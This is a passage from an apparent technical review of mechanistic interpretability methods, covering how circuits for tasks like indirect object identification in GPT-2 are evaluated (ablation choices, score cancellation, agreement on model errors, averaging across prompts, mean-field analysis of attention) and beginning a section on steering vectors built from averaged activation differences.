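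Researchers test a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the remaining performance. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This removes information that varies between those prompts, such as which name appears where, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. When they ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

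Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from another prompt instead of an average. The replacement is a real activation, but it can bring in misleading details from the other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared this with mean ablation on the IOI circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating individual edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. One version of the test, which they thought best represented the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. The 87% score therefore depends partly on how the circuit was tested.

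### Scores that cancel across prompts and positions

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a common method that orders the steps differently from Syed and colleagues. It averages the signed scores over prompts, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages. An edge whose scores are positive on some prompts and negative on others can therefore drop out of the circuit, like the component in the first section whose effects of +1 and −1 averaged to zero.

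Even the sign of an average can change from one data sample to another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed average edge scores for IOI in GPT-2 small on each of ten random samples of the data. Of the edges with a non-zero average, 9.1% had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. The researchers tried keeping only edges whose score was reliably positive or reliably negative.

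They judged the result with two measures, both of which combine circuits of many sizes. One measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the other measures how far their performance is from the model's. On GPT-2's validation prompts, the filter made the circuits better at the task, raising the score from 2.93 to 3.19, but worse as descriptions of the model, more than doubling the distance from 0.041 to 0.097. On Gemma-2, a newer model, the filter improved both measures.

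But ranking edges by absolute value can fill a circuit with connections that work against each other, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns. Nikankin and colleagues therefore reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and chose the rest by absolute value. This reduced the distance for GPT-2 from 0.041 to 0.022. The best share varied between models and tasks, so they had to tune it each time. Removing every negative edge would be a mistake, because the negative name movers are part of how GPT-2 does the task.

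Scores also cancel within a single prompt, because most automatic methods add up an edge's scores across all token positions. Suppose three edges have the following scores in a 12-token prompt.

| Edge | Scores by position | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | +5 at one, −5 at another, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | +1 at eight, 0 elsewhere | 8 | 8 | 1 |
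| C | +1 at all twelve | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Edge A has by far the strongest effect at any one position, but it ranks last by the signed sum, second by the sum of absolute values, and first only by the maximum.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the rule for combining scores across positions affects which edges rank highest for IOI in GPT-2 small. Switching from signed sums to sums of absolute values replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and switching from sums of absolute values to the maximum replaced 17.5%. Using the same rule on a different sample of prompts changed fewer than 4% of the top edges, so sampling error does not explain these differences.

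To fix this, they score each edge separately at each position. If prompts differ in length, they first match up parts with the same role, such as the subject of the sentence. On a task where GPT-2 completes a range of years, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Position-aware circuits for IOI also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. But the method still averages signed scores over prompts, so effects can cancel across prompts.

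Cancellation across positions can be milder. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in five models, on prompts that contain a repeated passage, adding signed scores across positions lost only 7–13% of their total size. The final position, where the model makes its prediction, held 64–74% of the total, which probably left less to cancel.

A component's effects can even cancel at a single position, if it raises the logit difference directly but lowers it through later layers. Kramár and colleagues point out that when the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient estimate can make the total look far smaller than it is. They repeat the estimate, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and average the absolute values of the results. This recovered some important components that the ordinary estimate had missed.

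### Early warnings from individual prompts

These fixes give a better list of the edges that matter on average, but the usual test of the finished circuit is also an average. In 2024, several studies looked at individual prompts. Miller and colleagues calculated what percentage of the model's logit difference the IOI circuit recovered on each prompt. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

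Values that extreme can arise when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, which gives little weight to prompts where the model's difference is near zero and it is therefore closest to making a mistake.

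uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the circuit's worst cases. They combined 1,000 ordinary IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, tested the circuit on all one million pairs with resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's. This is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It averaged 5.15, with a standard deviation of 1.70, but the worst pair reached 14.64.

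The worst pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts, which would make their average effect small. The data contained only eight different objects, so others may also make the circuit diverge from the model. A circuit for the years task did better. Its worst divergence was 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

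They also worked out how many prompts a researcher needs to put an upper limit on a high percentile of the divergence. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This holds for any distribution, but it doesn't limit how large the divergence can be in the remaining 1% of cases.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the circuit can outperform the model. They added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the final one, so that both names appeared twice. The circuit is supposed to work by ruling out the repeated name, so it should have failed on these prompts. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. When the prompt mentioned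 Mary three times, the model's fell to 1.23, while the circuit's was 3.17.

The test itself had given the circuit the answer by removing the information that makes these prompts hard for the full model. The circuit's duplicate-detecting heads operate only at the second mention of John. Mean ablation removes the corresponding signal about Mary, so the S-inhibition heads always act against John. In the full model, one of these heads divides its attention between the second mentions of both names.

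### The model's own errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues applied this kind of scrutiny to ordinary IOI prompts. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts and found 884 where it preferred the wrong name. They then measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. They call the second rate "error agreement".

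They tested the original hand-made circuit and circuits from three automatic methods: ACDC, EAP-IG (a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients) and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. The table gives the results under mean ablation. Average faithfulness rescales the average logit difference so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The last column combines the two agreement figures, using the error rate of 0.884%.

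| Circuit | Average faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong | Overall agreement |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Hand-made | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always the right name | – | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The hand-made circuit's overall agreement with the model is 0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% = 98.8%. It would have been 99.5% if the circuit had reproduced all of the model's errors, and 98.6% if it had reproduced none. The bottom row shows a hypothetical program that always gives the right name. This program agrees with the model more often than any of the four circuits, although it reproduces none of the model's errors.

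The average logit difference is even less sensitive. Suppose that on each of the model's errors, the wrong name's logit is 0.5 higher than the right name's in the model, but 0.5 lower in a circuit. This changes the average by 0.00884 × 1, or about 0.009, which is a quarter of a percent of 3.56. Some researchers also discard the errors before testing. Haklay and colleagues, for example, used only IOI prompts that the model answers correctly, so their tests could not have detected the problem.

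All three automatic methods searched for circuits whose output probabilities matched the model's, whether or not the model was right. But they averaged the mismatch over the 13,000 prompts used in the search, and the model got only 135 of those wrong.

GPT-2's error rate on IOI depends on how researchers build and score the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy in its own run. With errors that common, overall agreement between the circuit and the model would be a better warning that the circuit is wrong about the model's errors.

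### Restoring the missing heads

The hand-made circuit might miss the model's errors because those errors come from heads it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position. The search rewarded extra agreement on errors and penalized large circuits and lost agreement elsewhere. It added 63 head positions to the original 26.

On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts it got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar structure gave error agreement of between 17% and 41%. Adding a constant to the repeated name's logit, chosen to lose about as much agreement on correct prompts, gave only 20%. The improvement therefore depends on which heads the researchers restored, and doesn't come just from making the wrong name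 more likely across all prompts. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 percentage points, above the intended limit of 0.5 points.

The repaired circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost agreement with the model on 106 other prompts, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.12 percentage points. A search guided by overall agreement would have been unlikely to add 63 head positions for so small a gain.

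One error occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is Sara. GPT-2 small and the repaired circuit rank Courtney above Sara, while the original circuit ranks Sara higher. The restored heads add information about the object, the bone. This changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on about the repeated name, which changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name.

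In a test of this explanation on all 137 newly reproduced errors, feeding the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit was enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of them. In another test, replacing the object information carried by the restored heads with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object brought back the right name on 107 prompts. When the output of the S-inhibition heads was held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads.

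They do not know which property of the object matters. Still, the result fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces, because in both cases the object affects the model in a way the original circuit leaves out.

Some errors instead come from five heads in the first layer that change how the model represents the right name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. Transferring only this change to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

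### How far the result extends

A model's preference between answers tends to be weak when it makes an error, and any small difference between circuit and model could reverse a weak preference. To test whether this explains why the circuit disagrees with the model on errors, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct prompt on which the model's preference was about equally strong. On IOI, the hand-made circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts but only 14.8% of the errors, so weak preferences explain very little of the disagreement on that task.

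They explain much more on some other tasks. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of the questions that the model got right. Agreement fell to 46.7% on the matched questions, below the 54.9% on questions the model got wrong. In some other settings, including Gemma-2 on the easier ARC questions, a gap of 15 to 21 points remained.

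The ablation method also affects these results. With resampling instead of mean ablation, the hand-made IOI circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct prompts fell to 91.2%. For a hand-made circuit on the Python documentation task, resampling reduced the gap between agreement on correct prompts and agreement on errors from 41 points to 8, mostly because agreement on correct prompts fell from 77% to 47%. A small gap is good only if both agreement rates are high. Circuits usually reproduce correct answers better than errors, but there are exceptions. On the same task, an EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

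If circuits miss errors because errors are rare, giving errors more weight should help. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on IOI with errors making up half of the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A set of 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar result, 44.2% and 91.4%. (Grouping similar prompts before averaging, or finding a circuit for each prompt, is a different approach, which the next section covers.)

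The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain this either. Gemma-2 wrongly answered 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Overall agreement on the test questions was about 70%, which is low enough to show that the circuit matches the model poorly, but the researcher still has to separate right answers from wrong ones to see where it fails most.

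High error agreement would not prove that a circuit contains the right mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with values from prompts the model gets wrong, the IOI circuits reproduced more errors. But just raising the logit of the repeated name reproduced at least as many. They therefore treat error agreement as a test that a good circuit must pass, to be followed by patching experiments like those on the Sara and Courtney prompt.

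## One averaged circuit, one mechanism or several

Most automatic methods for finding circuits average each edge's score over all the prompts for a task and return one circuit, even if the model uses one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how much this matters. One found that a circuit for one version of a task often does badly on another version. The other extracted 75 circuits with different edges and concluded that they all did the same computation.

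### A circuit for two tasks at once

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the averaging step by mixing an addition task ("10 + 50 =") with an entity-binding task, in which the model has to remember which object goes with which label. For example, if a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model has to say what box D contains. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges. Faithfulness again runs from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for the full model.

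| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|--|--|--|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit was almost useless on entity binding, and vice versa, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. From those scores alone, a researcher would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither, so it is mostly a merger of the two.

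Averaging can merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. Suppose one edge scores 10 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt, another edge does the reverse, and thousands of minor edges score 1 on everything. In an even mixture, the two specialised edges both average 5, so both enter the circuit. If additions made up only 5% of the prompts, the addition edge would average 0.5, rank below the minor edges and drop out. The averaged circuit therefore depends on how common each mechanism is in the data. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with a task about continuing a repeated sequence in GPT-2, the merged circuit matched a dedicated circuit on IOI only once IOI made up 40% of the prompts.

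With EAP-IG, the circuit from an even mixture of two tasks scored at least 0.46 on both in all ten combinations of model and task pair. But averaging doesn't always merge the mechanisms. With ordinary edge attribution patching, the mixture of addition and entity binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the average mostly dropped the entity-binding mechanism.

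### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Researchers don't normally mix tasks, so it matters more whether a single task can contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In some IOI variants, they added a third person or replaced the names with letters ("Person X"), and in some entity-binding variants they asked about a different object in the list. They found a circuit for each variant separately and tested it on variants that differed in one respect.

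This is a cross-condition transfer test. To test whether the circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they calculated its shortfall,

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where f is the faithfulness score, C is a variant's circuit and D is its set of test prompts. The shortfall is how much worse the borrowed circuit does on variant j than variant j's own circuit.

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6.

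For example, some prompts for Qwen2.5-7B listed eight objects and asked about one of them. On questions about the last object, the last-object circuit scored 0.93 and the first-object circuit only 0.27, so the transfer failed. In the other direction, the last-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, where the first-object circuit itself scored 0.80, so that transfer succeeded. (The test counts only shortfalls. A score of 1.22 passes even though it means that the circuit exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer.)

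Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Rai and colleagues treat only those 7 as strong evidence of different mechanisms, since transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other. Three of the 7 involved questions about the last object in a list. Another three came from replacing names with letters in IOI, which broke transfer in both directions in all three models they tested. Some of the 7 failed only narrowly, including one with a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

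The noise floor also doesn't measure how much a circuit would change if the researchers extracted it again from different prompts of the same variant, because it resamples only the test prompts and keeps the circuit fixed. In entity binding on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit from lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit from lists of two objects scored 0.82 on them. The three-object circuit is probably a poor one, but the test's rule counts all six of its pairings with other list lengths as one-way transfer. The 86 one-way results are therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

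### Sorting the prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups that the model seems to process in the same way, then finds a circuit for each group. This changes which prompts are averaged together but not the method for finding circuits.

They form the groups from the edge scores of individual prompts. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. This turns the prompt into a list of ones and zeros, with about a million entries for Llama-3.1 8B. They compress each list to 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between prompts, then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group similar prompts. The algorithm has no information about each prompt's task or variant.

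On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits from the IOI clusters did well on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all sequence prompts, and the reverse held for the circuits from the sequence clusters. When the researchers instead split the prompts into random groups, every group's circuit worked on both tasks.

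Within a single task, the results were more mixed. For the 7 pairs that transferred in neither direction, at least 87% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits from these clusters split clearly by variant in 4 of the 7 pairs, compared with 2 for circuits from random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random grouping.

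The researchers also had to set the number of clusters equal to the number of variants, because their automatic rule split single variants into several clusters. Someone with an unlabelled set of prompts wouldn't know the right number.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

Some circuits differ even though they implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied how common the words in a prompt were, which the task doesn't depend on. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt came from one frequency band, so they were about equally common in the Pythia models' training text.

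The researchers ran ACDC on four frequency bands and a control set with words from all four. They ran each extraction three times, with fresh words each time, in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (measured as edges in both divided by edges in either), and the difference was larger than chance would explain. Someone comparing only the edges might conclude that each model has partly separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

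To test this, they started with a core of edges shared by all five conditions' circuits. They added the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. If those edges did something specific to one frequency band, they should help far less on the other bands.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own condition | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
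|--|--|--|--|--|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers call this phantom specialization because the circuits' structural differences do not correspond to different functions. A small advantage of at most 0.029 remained on the edges' own condition. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the ablated activations with zeros, but that harsher ablation also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which left little to compare.

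The size of the shared core depends heavily on the rule for combining circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. Redundant routes in the model would explain this difference. Suppose that either of two routes is enough for copying, and ACDC keeps route A in three circuits and route B in the other two. Requiring all five circuits to agree removes both routes, so the core fails, while a majority vote keeps route A, which is enough for copying.

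The same redundancy would explain why repeated extractions gave such different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one extraction did almost exactly as well on another extraction's test prompts as on its own. This suggests that the noise that Rai and colleagues' floor omits is small for copying tasks, although the three-object circuit's poor performance suggests it can be large elsewhere.

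Pooling the models would have been misleading too. Across all five, the share of a circuit's edges that appeared in every condition correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's size relative to the whole model, but within single models the correlation averaged 0.01. The pooled figure reflects differences between the models, so it is not evidence about frequency bands.

### Could these tests have found a difference?

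*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes interchange tests that don't rely on circuits. These tests insert the model's activation at the final token of a prompt from one band into a run on a prompt from another band, then check whether the model gives the first prompt's answer. In models above 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). The activation may already contain the answer by then, so the test is better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share a way of computing it.

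A failure to find separate mechanisms means little unless the same tests can find them when they exist. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy whatever followed it, and the other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, did the opposite.

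The researchers then ran their circuit tests on those six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other; transfer was −6%, compared with 81–97% between frequency conditions. So the tests can detect clearly separate mechanisms, but this doesn't show that they would detect partly overlapping ones, which a large pretrained model may have.

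The transfer tests also depend on keeping only the circuit's edges. A common alternative keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This looser test raised the accuracy of the all-five core by 0.22 to 0.85, which would make a badly incomplete circuit seem almost complete.

The main results come from one family of models and one copying task. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement found transfer of 94–99% between matched frequency bands. Like most circuits in the previous section, these don't distinguish between token positions, so the transfer test couldn't detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

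Word frequency affects how the models process a prompt. With rare words, the models settled on their final prediction 78–90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The edges can therefore be interchangeable even though the timing differs.

### Different edges, different mechanisms?

Rai and colleagues changed the form of the prompt, for example by varying the number of people or the object in question, which could plausibly require a different computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the words. The two studies agree on the kind of task they both cover, since Rai and colleagues found that all nine pairs transferred in both directions on their sequence task, which is also a form of copying.

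Both also show that overlap between edges is a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism. In Rai and colleagues' data, circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, and pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45. But in Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by only 0.37 and still seemed to do the same computation. The models and extraction methods differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed cut-off below which circuits must have different mechanisms seems unlikely.

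One-way transfer is ambiguous as well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two less common bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the less common ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as one-way transfer. The researchers attribute it to circuit size, because ACDC kept more edges for rarer words, including most of the edges in the other circuits. Size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs, since those circuits all contained 5% of the model's edges, but the Pythia result shows that one-way transfer can occur without a separate mechanism.

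### The same heads with different inputs

Circuits can also differ in mechanism while using the same components. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a circuit for each prompt. They start from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. They split each head's input into pieces, each from one earlier component and along one direction. They then remove the pieces in order of how much they contribute to the head's attention, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend where it did. Repeating this for the earlier heads that produced those signals gives the circuit.

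When clustered, IOI circuits from GPT-2 small split cleanly into two groups, one from prompts that mention the recipient first and the other from prompts that mention the recipient second. The wording of the template made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead formed many smaller clusters based on wording. A grouping of prompts that suits one model therefore may not suit another.

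Both GPT-2 clusters use the same name mover head, but it receives very different signals in each. When the recipient's name comes second, four earlier heads add a signal to that name, automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to the name with that signal. When the recipient comes first, this can't work, and the circuit relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. Franco and colleagues consider such descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive, because a language model wrote and judged them. About 63% of the GPT-2 signals had descriptions that passed a statistical test.

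The transfer results for the same two name orders in GPT-2 are less clear. In Rai and colleagues' tests, the circuit from prompts with the recipient second scored 0.55 on prompts with the recipient first, close to the 0.59 scored by those prompts' own circuit. The circuit from recipient-first prompts scored only 0.52 on recipient-second prompts, far below the 0.85 scored by their own circuit. So transfer worked in only one direction between prompts that appear to use different signals.

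A transfer test on edges can succeed even when the model uses the same edges in different ways, because keeping an edge preserves whatever signal passes along it. The copying study also has this limitation, and it explicitly leaves open whether the frequency bands use different features inside a component.

Tracing each prompt separately avoids merging mechanisms, but the results still depend on the choice of prompts. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their clusters don't cover the errors that the averaged IOI circuit failed to reproduce.

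### Using the average as a baseline

In all of this work, researchers average over prompts in the hope that the result will explain the model. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, instead use the average as a baseline. They work out what an attention head does on average for each kind of token, then study how its behaviour in a particular context differs from that average.

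An attention head adds a vector to the current token's activation. This vector is a weighted sum of "value" vectors that the head reads from the current and earlier tokens, and the attention paid to each token is its weight. The researchers replace these quantities with averages over a large body of text. They estimate the head's average contribution to tokens of type s (every occurrence of "October", for instance) as

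ẑₛ = Σₜ Pₛₜ v(cₜ).

Here Pₛₜ is the average attention a token of type s pays to tokens of type t, counting cases where t is absent as zero. The centroid cₜ is the average activation of type t at that layer, and v converts an activation into the value vector the head reads. The researchers call this estimate a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average.

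The mean-field formula assumes that attention and value vary independently. Suppose a head gives the word "bank" an attention of 0.9 in half of its contexts, where its value is +1, and 0.1 in the other half, where its value is −1. The true average contribution is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. The formula multiplies the average attention, 0.5, by the average value, 0, and gets 0, because it doesn't account for the head paying more attention to the word when the word has a particular meaning. The formula also applies v to an average activation instead of averaging v's outputs, but the researchers found that this caused little error.

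Adler and colleagues estimated these averages for the 1,000 most common token types, which made up about two thirds of the text, using samples of 1.5 to 2 million tokens. To predict how each type's average activation would change, they started from the model's input embeddings and applied the average attention and the model's own feed-forward blocks layer by layer, without running the model on any text.

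They compared the predictions with the real averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the similarity exceeded 0.9 through the middle layers and stayed above 0.75 in the last layer. It stayed well above 0.75 through most of Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3-14B, but the Llama models did not fit this pattern. Predictions were worse when the researchers replaced the average attention with counts of how often words appear near each other, or used the first layer's average attention in every layer.

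These scores compare one average with another, so the prediction for "bank" could score well even if the model treats riverbanks and lenders quite differently.

The mean field describes a model much more completely early in training than later. At that early stage, replacing the attention heads' behaviour with the mean field for common tokens left the loss on real text almost unchanged in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The model and its mean field diverged around when the model learned induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. No fixed average over token types can do this, because the right token to copy depends on the prompt.

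To study such behaviour in a trained model, the researchers predict a head's attention in each context. For each type in the prompt, they take the average attention from the current token's type to that type when it is present, then rescale these averages to sum to 1. If a head's averages for the three types in a prompt are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted attention is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the head actually puts 0.9 on the third token, because that token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, the prediction for it is 0.7 too low.

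The mean-field deviation is the head's actual contribution minus its predicted contribution, which is the sum of each type's average value vector multiplied by the predicted attention. Part of the deviation comes from unusual attention, as in this example, and the rest comes from tokens whose value vectors in this context differ from their usual ones.

In controlled tests of induction and of learning from a few examples in the prompt, the deviation was larger when the model relied more on information in the prompt. Heads that earlier research had linked to in-context learning ranked near the top by average deviation, but so did heads that respond to a token's position. The baseline depends only on token types, so position and grammar also contribute to the deviation. A large deviation therefore doesn't by itself identify in-context learning.

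Adler and colleagues tested whether the deviations matter to the model's output by turning them into function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. They chose the heads with the largest deviations and averaged those deviations over prompts for one task. The resulting vectors transferred the task about as well as vectors from heads chosen by a standard intervention-based method. Choosing heads by their deviation takes far less compute because it needs only a single forward pass.

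## Steering vectors made from averaged activation differences

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The function vectors in the previous section are one kind. To make a more common kind, researchers take pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, and average the differences over a few hundred pairs.

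Most steering experiments test only whether adding a vector changes the model's behaviour. Showing that the model also uses this direction when it produces the behaviour unaided requires separate evidence.

### How to make a steering vector

The most studied method is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a set of questions that each have two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. A question about short-sightedness, for instance, might offer $10 now or $100 in a week. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with each answer's letter added at the end, and records the activation at that letter in one chosen layer. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference for each question, and the steering vector is the mean of these differences:

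v = (1/N) × Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

Here N is the number of questions, a is the activation, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds λv to its activation at the same layer. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ should suppress the behaviour.

The mean of the differences equals the mean activation for one kind of answer minus the mean for the other, so researchers also call the method difference in means. Matching each positive answer with a negative answer to a different question would produce the same vector, so the vector doesn't show whether the differences point in similar directions from pair to pair.

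### When a single vector is exactly right

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) starts from an ideal case in which the positive and negative activations in every pair differ by the same vector. The mean of the differences is then that vector, and adding it to a negative activation gives the positive one from the same pair.

In practice the differences vary. Im and Li prove that the mean is still the best single vector, if "best" means the smallest average squared distance between a steered negative activation and its positive partner. The reason fits on one line. If d is the difference in a randomly chosen pair and m is the mean difference, then for any vector v

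E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖².

Choosing v = m makes the last term zero. The term before it is the spread of the pairs around their mean, which no choice of v can reduce. Im and Li point out that the mean minimises the average error but does not guarantee the best result for every sample.

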